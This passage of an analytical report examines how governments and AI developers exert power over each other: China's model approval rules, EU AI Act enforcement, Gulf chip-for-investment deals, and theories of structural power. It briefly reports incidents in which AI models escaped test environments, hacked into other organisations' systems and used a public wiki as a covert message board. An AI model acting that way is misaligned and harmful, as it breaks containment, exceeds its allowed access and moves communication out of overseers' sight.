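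Testing before release also misses what happens inside the company. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's test environment, with reduced safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how developers contain and use their models. An institute that gets a model 30 days before launch cannot observe what the developer was doing with it six months earlier.

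## How does the relationship differ in China, the EU and the Gulf?

The American government can give orders to most frontier developers because they are American companies that use American-designed chips. Other governments have to bargain with what they have. China has strong developers of its own and controls them tightly. The EU has customers American developers want, and the Gulf states have money, energy and land.

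### China approves models before the public sees them

A Chinese developer needs official approval before it opens a chatbot to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, any generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its output must also be "aligned with core socialist values", in the translation that Singh and Reuel quote. They report that DeepSeek censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan.

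TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, turned this requirement into a test that companies can prepare for. The company writes at least 2,000 questions and tests its model on 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every question about politics.

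On testing, Chinese developers know more about what their government wants than American developers do, because the US framework for testing frontier models is secret. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can still delay a registration or demand changes, and a company has little chance of beating it in court. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so it doesn't seem to be using the system to keep the number of AI products small. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they give the state much more control over what the public sees than over what a laboratory trains.

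The state also owns small stakes in subsidiaries of some of the largest companies. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a fund linked to the CAC had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. One director can't outvote two others, but can read internal documents and object to a plan before the company announces it. The other directors also know that the regulator could block a product anyway, so these "golden shares" probably give the state more information than extra power.

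Chinese companies have seen regulators punish firms that displease the authorities. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China.

Chinese AI companies also find it difficult to move people and technology abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Since 2020 China has required a licence to export certain recommendation algorithms, including the one behind TikTok.

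China's government still claimed authority over Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, after the company moved its head office to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and within weeks China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal.

### What Chinese developers gain, and where they disagree with the state

In return, Chinese developers have a huge home market with almost no American competition. Beijing is only partly responsible, since OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users in China. Public money also helps. In March 2025 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised money from funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's to do the same work.

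The state also makes wide use of Chinese models. According to Singh and Reuel, hundreds of products and government services in China use DeepSeek's models, as do mass surveillance systems, and the military is exploring them for intelligence and combat. Chinese media and officials have also cited the company as proof that the country can succeed despite American export controls.

This adoption gives DeepSeek less leverage than the Pentagon's use of Claude gave Anthropic. A ministry can download DeepSeek's model and run it without the company's help. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish capable open-weight models. If DeepSeek demanded something unwelcome, the ministry could keep its current copy and get its next model from one of those companies. DeepSeek gains mostly prestige and official goodwill, which are valuable in China, but the state can take them away.

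Commercial interests and state aims have diverged most clearly over chips. Developers want the best chips they can get, while the state wants them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to help those firms improve. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. A month later the newspaper reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

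Some companies have got around the shortage by renting data centres in South-East Asia, where they can use Nvidia chips without importing them or openly defying Beijing. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals above a certain size, so Washington may push Chinese developers towards Huawei more effectively than Beijing has.

There is no well-known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Outsiders can rarely tell whether Chinese developers are happy to work with their military or have concluded from Alibaba's experience that open disagreement is too risky.

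### What the EU asks of foreign developers

The EU hosts no frontier developer, so its leverage comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. Marciniak explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities and doesn't give people a direct claim against every private company. The EU therefore relies on ordinary legislation to regulate developers. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

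Each of these companies has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act adds duties for models that may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses them. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

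The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes four main powers:

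- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model and test it, or have outside experts do so.
- Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce risks, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaking the rules, for giving misleading answers or for refusing access.

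Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, lets companies facing a fine see the case file and respond in writing. By contrast, Anthropic said the American government gave it 90 minutes to take Fable offline. The European process protects developers much better, but it would be slow if a model were already dangerous.

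### How much would a European penalty hurt?

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. If $T$ is that turnover:

$$F_{\text{max}} = \max(€15\text{ million},\ 0.03\,T)$$

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its total for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine will be about $1.5 billion. By comparison, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October.

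Losing the European market would usually cost a developer more than the maximum fine. If a developer earns 15% of its revenue in the EU, a year without those sales would cost it five times the maximum fine in revenue, though the loss of profit would be smaller because it would also have fewer customers to serve. The fine would exceed the lost revenue only if the EU brought in less than 3% of the company's revenue.

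But withdrawing a model would also hurt Europeans who had built products around it, and they would probably complain to the Commission as loudly as the developer. A threat to ban one model is therefore more believable than a threat to ban all of a developer's models, since customers could move to an older version or a competitor. The Commission could also start with a narrower order, such as one to disable a particular function in Europe.

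### The first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says that officials had been very cooperative until then and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers but didn't name the companies. The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the AI Office, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received one.

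Those two companies already had a bigger problem, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but wouldn't say when it was filed. The date matters because the law requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

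On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating both companies by October, and asks whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

The companies can argue that the Act does not apply here, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into someone else's server is arguably being tested in those conditions. The Commission can also argue that the duty to manage systemic risks covers a model's whole life, including development. If the companies won, the EU would have little power over how they contain models they are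 still building in California, though it would still have power over the models they sell in Europe.

The AI Office also has few people to confront these companies. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even if all 38 work on advanced models, the total would be only 78. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030.

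A panel of 60 independent experts advises EU officials, who also get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission had the power to demand it.

American law could still interfere with this testing. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to European officials too. If the US government issued another such order while the EU was demanding access, the developer would have to break US or EU rules or withdraw its model from Europe. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government.

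### Delays and pressure from abroad

Companies have won some delays. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans. The EU has since postponed these rules to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen notes.

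The delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. Developers do have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to EUbusiness, but few customers will still want such old models by then. The lobbying therefore succeeded mainly on rules that also burden European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. The EU had less reason to soften rules that mostly burden a few American companies. The same package of changes also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

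Washington has also put pressure on the EU. American officials argued for light regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That August, Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies. The threat was serious for the EU, which needs American chips for the data centres it plans to build.

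The EU nonetheless began enforcement on the planned date. It has since relied mostly on dialogue, but it is hard to know whether American pressure is the reason. The Commission had already called dialogue its first choice, and a new regulator with few staff would probably have started gently anyway.

A developer can refuse to launch in Europe, or launch late. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. This pressure works best when Europeans have no good substitute, because otherwise a competitor that accepts the rules gets the customers.

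Singh and Reuel expect many companies to follow the EU's standards worldwide because a single set of procedures is simpler, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. This is plausible for paperwork, since a developer that has written a risk assessment for the EU can reuse it elsewhere with little extra work. It is less plausible for restrictions that make the product worse, because a company can switch off a function in Europe and keep it everywhere else.

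The EU has mostly avoided another source of influence, owning stakes in AI developers. Virkkunen said in June 2026 that the EU was unlikely to buy any, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Trump administration was considering buying stakes at the time.

### Gulf money and electricity in exchange for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can offer developers capital, land and large amounts of electricity. Both countries need chips and companies that know how to use them. Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to send the most advanced chips to either country.

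In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than five times that of Colossus 2. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

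Washington has released chips in instalments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, G42's allocation would use:

$$35{,}000 \times 2\text{ kW} = 70\text{ MW}$$

That is 1.4% of the campus's planned capacity, though American companies can get licences for their own chips there. The UAE's bargaining position weakens as it builds, because it has to commit land and power stations years in advance, while Washington can set new conditions each time it approves more chips.

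### Who controls a data centre in Abu Dhabi?

The Emirati government could seize the machines in a data centre, but it would be left with ageing chips and very little chance of buying more. American operators also control the customer accounts and the software, and could shut both off from abroad. Seizing the hardware therefore makes little sense while the UAE wants to remain in the AI business. The greater danger for a developer may be theft of a model's weights, because someone who copied them in Abu Dhabi could use them elsewhere without openly ending the partnership.

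American companies and officials have also used access to technology to push China out of the Gulf. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Huawei is a poor alternative for a Gulf state that thinks Washington is asking for too much, because it struggles to make enough chips for China and buying from it could end access to Nvidia's chips.

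Gulf states that host data centres also have to protect them. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE, and that a strike near another in Bahrain had damaged it. The attacks came during the war with Iran. A developer that moves computing to the Gulf to avoid delays on the American grid takes on a risk of military attack that it wouldn't face in the United States.

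### What MGX gets for its money

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, which G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. One person can therefore be involved in investing in American developers, buying chips for an Emirati one and advising the state on security.

MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It also joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. MGX has not clearly gained control of Stargate or any of the three companies. At Stargate, SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. At Anthropic, ordinary shares would give MGX as little power as they would give the US government.

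Gulf investors may still gain some informal influence. In a 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company would seek Gulf investment even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wanted purely financial investors but acknowledged that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them soft power and make their requests harder to resist. He worried much more about large data centres in the region than about shareholders, because he thought hardware gave a government more power.

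This soft power depends on how badly a developer needs the next investment. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, but by February 2026 MGX was one of the lead investors in its $30 billion funding round. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it can now refuse Gulf investors more easily than it could a year ago. A developer with less cash and fewer willing investors can't refuse them as easily.

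### Compared with the United States

| | What the state controls | What the state needs | What developers can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licences, federal contracts and emergency powers over companies based there | Models for its military and agencies, and continued AI investment | Contracts and voluntary requests, if they can survive the government's response |
| China | Public release, technology exports, staff travel and some board seats | Developers that can compete while using Chinese chips | Very little openly, though some have avoided Chinese chips by renting computing abroad |
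| EU | Access to its market, fines and orders to restrict models | Foreign models and chips | A European launch, but not the legal duties if they do launch |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | State capital, land and electricity | American chips, models and operators | Investment or a building site, if they have good offers elsewhere |

An American developer may be unable to keep an agreement with Brussels or Abu Dhabi because Washington can block access to the model or the chips. European and Gulf officials negotiating with an American developer therefore also have to consider what its government will accept. Beijing can similarly block the sale of a Chinese developer, as Meta discovered when it tried to buy Manus.

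## Which theories of power separate the channels best?

Law, purchasing, ownership, compute and technical reliance are useful headings, but many disputes belong under more than one. For example, the Commerce Department used an export law to cut off customers' access to the model Fable. Political scientists and sociologists have other ways of sorting such cases, most of them older than the AI industry.

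A good classification should pass three tests. Two people who know the facts of a case should put it in the same class, the class should show who has power over whom, and it should help predict who will give way. Five episodes make a fair trial, because they involve different channels and run in both directions:

- the export directive of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed within hours
- the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk
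- the limits Anthropic set on military use of Claude
- OpenAI's offer of 5% of its shares to the government
- American controls on selling advanced chips to China

### Twelve boxes for states and companies

Singh and Reuel ask who acts, the state or the company, and whether the action raises or lowers the other's power. The answers give four combinations. They then divide the mechanisms into three kinds. Political mechanisms include regulation, propaganda and geopolitical strategy. Economic ones include market strategies, trade policy, financial regulation and decisions about who gets resources. Technical ones concern infrastructure, computing and the process of innovation. This makes twelve boxes, and most of them have several examples, such as these:

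| | Political | Economic | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| State strengthens company | Favourable rules and loopholes | Subsidies | Priority access to chips and energy |
| State weakens company | Bans on foreign AI tools | Fines, antitrust cases, export controls | Compulsory safety checks |
| Company strengthens state | Help with surveillance | Growth and jobs | More efficient public services |
| Company weakens state | Lobbying for weak global rules | Threats to relocate | Secrecy about closed models |

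Each row has one case study. The Trump administration strengthened AI companies by repealing President Biden's order on AI safety and promoting the Stargate data-centre project. The EU weakened them with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms assess their risks and submit to outside audits. DeepSeek strengthened the Chinese state through censorship and surveillance. Meta weakened both the American and Russian states. Russia used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, and Russians later used Meta's platforms to share news their government wanted to suppress, until it banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

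The Meta case fits poorly because the Russian government ran the 2016 campaign, so one state was weakening another through a company's product. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a company like Meta means to undermine a state or is only an intermediary. They also acknowledge that they cover only a few major powers, take most of their evidence from 2023 to 2025, and have no measures of how much anyone's power changes.

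Their framework also leaves out countermoves. A company that helps a government watch its citizens makes the government stronger at first, but the government may come to depend on the company's technology. The same could happen with OpenAI's offer of shares. It belongs in the box where a company strengthens a state by economic means, but if the government then protected OpenAI because it was a shareholder, the box would not show OpenAI's gain.

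### One law in three columns

The rows of this framework work much better than the columns. Singh and Reuel count fines as economic, although a government can impose a fine only under a law. In their summary of the EU case, they class legislation as political, fines as economic and transparency requirements as technical, but all three are parts of the same statutes. A developer that breaks the AI Act can be fined and made to hand over information under that one law.

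Chip export controls also appear in all three columns. Singh and Reuel cite them as an example when discussing political measures, list export controls as economic, and count restricting companies' access to semiconductors as technical. They classify moving abroad to escape a law as political but threatening to move as economic. They treat surveillance as political in the general framework and as economic in the summary of the DeepSeek case.

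Stargate is even harder to classify. Its private partners planned to raise the money and the government mostly contributed encouragement, so it is debatable whether the project counts as state action. Yet one passage describes it as a $500 billion investment that the US Department of Energy intends to make, which would be one of the largest subsidies in history. The case study calls it a public-private partnership, and the summary table calls it "private-sector-led investment".

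Some of these are slips an editor could fix, but politics and economics would still be hard to separate in a tidier table. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that no market exists without the protection of political authority, and that every form of authority uses markets. If he was right, most interesting cases will be both political and economic.

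The three labels also tend to describe different things. "Political" usually refers to the instrument used, "economic" to the effect, and "technical" to the resource at stake. A fine under the AI Act is a legal instrument with an economic effect, so people who disagree about whether to call it political or economic may agree about everything else.

### Lobbyists, investment and outside options

Lindblom is best known for a theory of why governments listen to business. In his account, companies decide where capital goes, so politicians have to care about those decisions even if no company has lobbied them or given them money (Farrell and Newman, 2016, *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*). In a later essay, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom argued that a government has to induce people to invest or hire because it can't order them to, according to Farrelly's (2007) summary. If a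 policy discourages them, investment falls without anyone organising a protest, which Lindblom called an "automatic punishing recoil".

The June directive shows both the strength and the limit of this idea. Investment did not prevent the government from ordering Anthropic to switch off Fable, but the government could not have ordered the company to invent a better model. Commands work well for stopping things, but a government that wants new models, data centres or research usually has to offer companies incentives.

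Political scientists often call this kind of influence structural power and contrast it with instrumental power, which comes from lobbying, donations and friendly officials. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, point out that the contrast mixes up where power comes from with whether anyone has to use it deliberately. They separate the two:

| | Works automatically | Someone has to use it |
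|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | Officials hope for a job in the industry later | Lobbying and campaign donations |
| Structural power | Officials fear that companies will invest less | A company rejects a deal because it can earn its money elsewhere |

In one analogy, a company is a poker player. Structural power is the hand she holds, and instrumental power is everything else that helps her win, such as opponents who hope she will offer them a job. A company with structural power still has to use it, just as a player with a very good hand has to put her cards on the table.

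Culpepper and Reinke tested this on the bank rescues of 2008 and found that healthy banks got a better deal in Britain than in the United States. A theory based on instrumental power predicts the opposite, because American banks had powerful lobbyists and gave politicians a lot of money. The US Treasury put $125 billion into the nine largest banks, including healthy ones that didn't want the government as a shareholder. In Britain, the healthy banks Barclays, HSBC and Standard Chartered avoided taking state capital, which left the government owning shares in only the weakest banks.

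Their explanation is the banks' outside options. The big American banks expected to earn most of their future income in the United States, so they could not risk antagonising its regulators. One large British bank earned most of its revenue abroad, so it could refuse to take part, which ruined the government's plan to recapitalise the whole industry. The study covers only a few countries in one crisis, but it is better evidence than most theories of power have, because a rival theory led to a different prediction, which was wrong.

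The same reasoning fits Anthropic's refusal to drop its usage limits, since the Pentagon provided less than 1% of its revenue. In Culpepper and Reinke's terms, the refusal was a deliberate use of structural power. OpenAI's offer of shares looks more like instrumental power, because giving away shares is not part of making or selling AI models.

Governments can have outside options too. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, Culpepper (2016) recommends treating structural power as mutual dependence between states and large companies. Scholars of domestic politics tend to portray the American government as controlled by big business, while scholars of international politics portray it as powerful enough to pursue misbehaving banks across borders. Culpepper sees a good deal of truth in both views. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2017)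 adds that the structure of capitalism lets some states play companies off against each other. The Pentagon did this when it replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and others.

*Structural Power without Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) criticises this newer approach. Concentrating on individual bargains can hide advantages that all companies share. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for government favour, but both benefit if officials assume that AI investment must continue. Comparing who won a particular dispute would never reveal that shared advantage.

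### Shaping the rules and the players

The British scholar Susan Strange used "structural power" to mean something different. She was interested in who shapes the frameworks within which everyone else has to act, and she identified four of them:

- security: who protects people, and on what terms
- production: who makes things, and how
- finance: who can create and direct credit
- knowledge: who discovers, stores and shares what people know

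*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies this idea to AI and finds structural power in the control of finance, infrastructure, supply chains, cloud platforms and standards, as well as in the ownership of models. The idea suits countries such as Herrera's two examples, Spain and Chile, which may use AI widely without controlling the conditions for building it. Chile's choices can depend on decisions made in California even if no American official threatens it.

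Strange's four structures sort the five episodes less well. OpenAI's offer belongs mainly to finance, but the chip controls use the government's authority over security to restrict production, in order to limit what Chinese developers can learn to do. The export directive and Anthropic's usage limits both involve security and knowledge. Security appears almost everywhere because American officials use it to justify most of their actions towards AI companies.

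Strange also expected governments to lose power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) quotes her 1996 argument that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. This poorly describes the Friday when a government made one of the world's best AI models unavailable by that night. It fits the French and British governments better, since they lost access to a model with no say in the decision.

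Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, argued that scholars were stretching the term "power" to cover too much. Guzzini would keep it for what particular agents can do, and use "governance" for effects that no agent produces. On this view, the Pentagon had power over Anthropic, but the world's reliance on a few American cloud companies is partly governance, because nobody designed it.

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, took the opposite approach and made room for many meanings. They ask whether power works through dealings between actors who already exist or by making actors what they are, and whether the connection is direct or diffuse. This gives four types:

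- Compulsory power is one actor's direct control over another.
- Institutional power is indirect control through rules and organisations that the actor doesn't fully own.
- Structural power, in yet another sense of the term, comes from a relationship that makes both sides what they are, as with masters and slaves.
- Productive power works through shared ideas and categories, such as "rogue state", which affect how people treat whoever gets the label.

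Almost everything in the five episodes is compulsory power. This includes American export law, even though it works through an institution, because Barnett and Duvall say that an institution under one actor's total control is better understood as a tool of compulsory power. They also class military, economic and propaganda power as compulsory. Their four types of power would therefore not separate law from purchasing.

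Barnett and Duvall's scheme does draw attention to the power of labels, which the other theories miss. "Supply-chain risk" is a label as well as a legal finding, and it put Anthropic in a category that people associate with hostile foreign suppliers. Customers began to worry about the label before any court had decided what it required of them. The designation therefore combined compulsory power over the Pentagon's own purchases with productive power over other people's opinion of Anthropic. Barnett and Duvall would not see this overlap as a failure, since they never meant the four types to compete.

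### Cutting off and watching

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, start from the shape of economic networks. A newcomer to a network usually connects to whoever already has the most connections, so banking, communications and similar networks come to depend on a few hubs. Companies build the hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few people could watch everyone else.

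A government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner cooperate before it can use the hub to gather information or cut others off. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing two networks. With SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could do both. With the internet, the United States could gather information from the companies that ran the hubs, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require those companies to exclude another country.

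Chip controls fit this theory very well because a few companies dominate the supply chain and American law applies to most of them. The November 2026 rule adds surveillance by requiring data-centre owners to find out who is really renting their chips.

The export directive fits less well, because Anthropic is not much of a hub. Akimitsu puts the concentration of frontier-model usage at about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, against 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing the maximum by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it:

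$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}150} \approx 8.7$$

A customer in Paris who lost Fable could switch to other developers, though perhaps none had as good a model. A similar order to every American developer would have created a much more serious chokepoint. It was also unclear whether export law covered access to a model. This resembles the internet case, because the American government had authority over the company but may not have had the legal means to exclude foreigners.

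The other three episodes fall outside the theory. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the ordinary dependence of one party on another, and the Pentagon's need for Claude was ordinary dependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea as something that any "actor" in a network can exploit, which would cover cloud companies as well as states. But even this broader version explains little about a gift of shares.

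### Dependence on resources

Emerson measured A's power over B by B's dependence on A. The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar ideas to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their account, an organisation depends more on another party when the resource involved is more important, when that party has more say over who gets it and how they use it, and when there are fewer alternatives. Organisations try to become less dependent by finding new suppliers, merging, signing long contracts, inviting powerful outsiders onto their boards or lobbying for better rules.

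The Pentagon made one of these moves when it found new suppliers after its quarrel with Anthropic. OpenAI's offer resembles another, inviting a powerful outsider onto the board, except that the government would get shares and perhaps no seat. The offer also matches one of Emerson's remedies for the weaker side, which is to make the stronger side want more from the weaker side.

Pfeffer and Salancik's point about control over how a resource is used is especially helpful for understanding the dispute over Anthropic's usage limits. The Pentagon already had Claude, but it lacked full control over what Claude could do and objected to a supplier having that control. A theory based only on access to the model would not explain the dispute.

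The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a company gives way, an analyst can say it was dependent, and if it refuses, that it had alternatives. To avoid this circular reasoning, the analyst has to judge dependence before knowing the outcome, or at least from other evidence, such as contracts, revenue and the time needed to replace a supplier.

### Sorting the five episodes

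| | Export directive | Pentagon designation | Usage limits | Equity offer | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Reuel | State weakens company; economic, arguably all three | State weakens company; political and economic | Company weakens state; political or technical | Company strengthens state; economic | State weakens Nvidia; all three |
| Culpepper and Reinke | State power; company has a poor outside option | State power; company has a good outside option | Structural, deliberate | Instrumental, deliberate | State power over Nvidia's future income |
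| Strange | Security, knowledge | Security | Security, knowledge | Finance | Security, production, knowledge |
| Barnett and Duvall | Compulsory | Compulsory and productive | Compulsory | None unless it brings influence | Compulsory |
| Farrell and Newman | Weak chokepoint | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Chokepoint and surveillance |
| Resource dependence | Anthropic needs permission to serve its users | Anthropic needs customers who need the Pentagon | Pentagon needs Claude | OpenAI needs official goodwill | Chinese developers need Nvidia; Nvidia needs licences |

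No theory puts all five episodes into five separate classes. Almost every episode fits just one of Barnett and Duvall's types, but it is usually the same type, so the types barely distinguish the channels. Strange's structures and Singh and Reuel's columns distinguish the channels better, but some episodes fit two or three of them. Resource dependence covers every episode, but it separates them only once someone names the resource.

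Singh and Reuel's framework shows the direction of power most clearly, because its rows start with who acts on whom. Emerson's equations also do this, and have the advantage of covering both directions at once. In the dispute over Claude, for example, the Pentagon needed the model while Anthropic needed the Pentagon's approval. Strange's four headings don't show direction, since "knowledge" could describe a developer's power over a government or the reverse.

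The best test of the theories' predictions compares how Anthropic responded to pressure from the same government in February and in June, less than four months apart. In February it refused the Pentagon's terms, but in June it took Fable offline on the day it received the order. Singh and Reuel's rows don't predict different results, because both episodes are cases of a state weakening a company. Barnett and Duvall's types don't either, because both episodes are compulsory power. Lobbying doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic was spending record amounts on it when it complied.

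Outside options explain it fairly well. In February the company risked a contract it could easily do without. In June it had no legal way to sell its best models to foreigners, who matter a great deal to its future. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted at the time that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their most advanced models.

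This explanation has two problems. First, the directive was a legal order, while the Pentagon's terms were an offer that Anthropic was free to decline. A company would probably obey the Commerce Department even if little money were at stake, because its executives don't want to go to prison. Second, Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused, and Anthropic later told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions. If the company foresaw even part of that loss, its outside option was worse than the size of the contract suggests, and it refused partly on principle. Emerson's version of the theory can allow for this because it counts how much each side wants a thing, but nobody could have measured Anthropic's attachment to its limits from its finances.

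The other episodes test the theories less. Nvidia agreed to give up a quarter of its revenue from H200 sales to China, as expected of a company that can't make those sales without a licence. But shipments later stopped despite American approval, and a theory that covered only Nvidia and Washington would not have predicted that, because it would leave out what Beijing wanted. OpenAI's offer hasn't yet forced anyone to give way.

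### Recording the instrument, the resource and the effect

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for the instrument, the resource that one side depended on and the resulting effect. An analyst could record each in its own column.

It's useful to record both the resource a channel relies on and the type of power it involves, because neither can always be inferred from the other. A table in *Power in global governance*, which comes from research on global health, lists eight kinds of power and matches seven of them to Barnett and Duvall's types. Physical and economic power are very different resources, but both count as compulsory. Moral power counts as both compulsory and productive.

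Separate columns would describe the five episodes like this:

| Episode | Instrument | Resource depended on | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive | Letter requiring an export licence | Permission to serve foreign users | Fable offline for 18 days; Anthropic promised closer cooperation |
| Pentagon designation | Finding under procurement law | Business from the Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic lost military work but kept its limits |
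| Usage limits | Contract terms | Claude on classified systems | Pentagon changed suppliers |
| Equity offer | Proposed gift of shares | Official goodwill | No announced deal |
| Chip controls | Export licences and a tariff | Permission to sell to China | Nvidia accepted a 25% charge, then stopped shipping |

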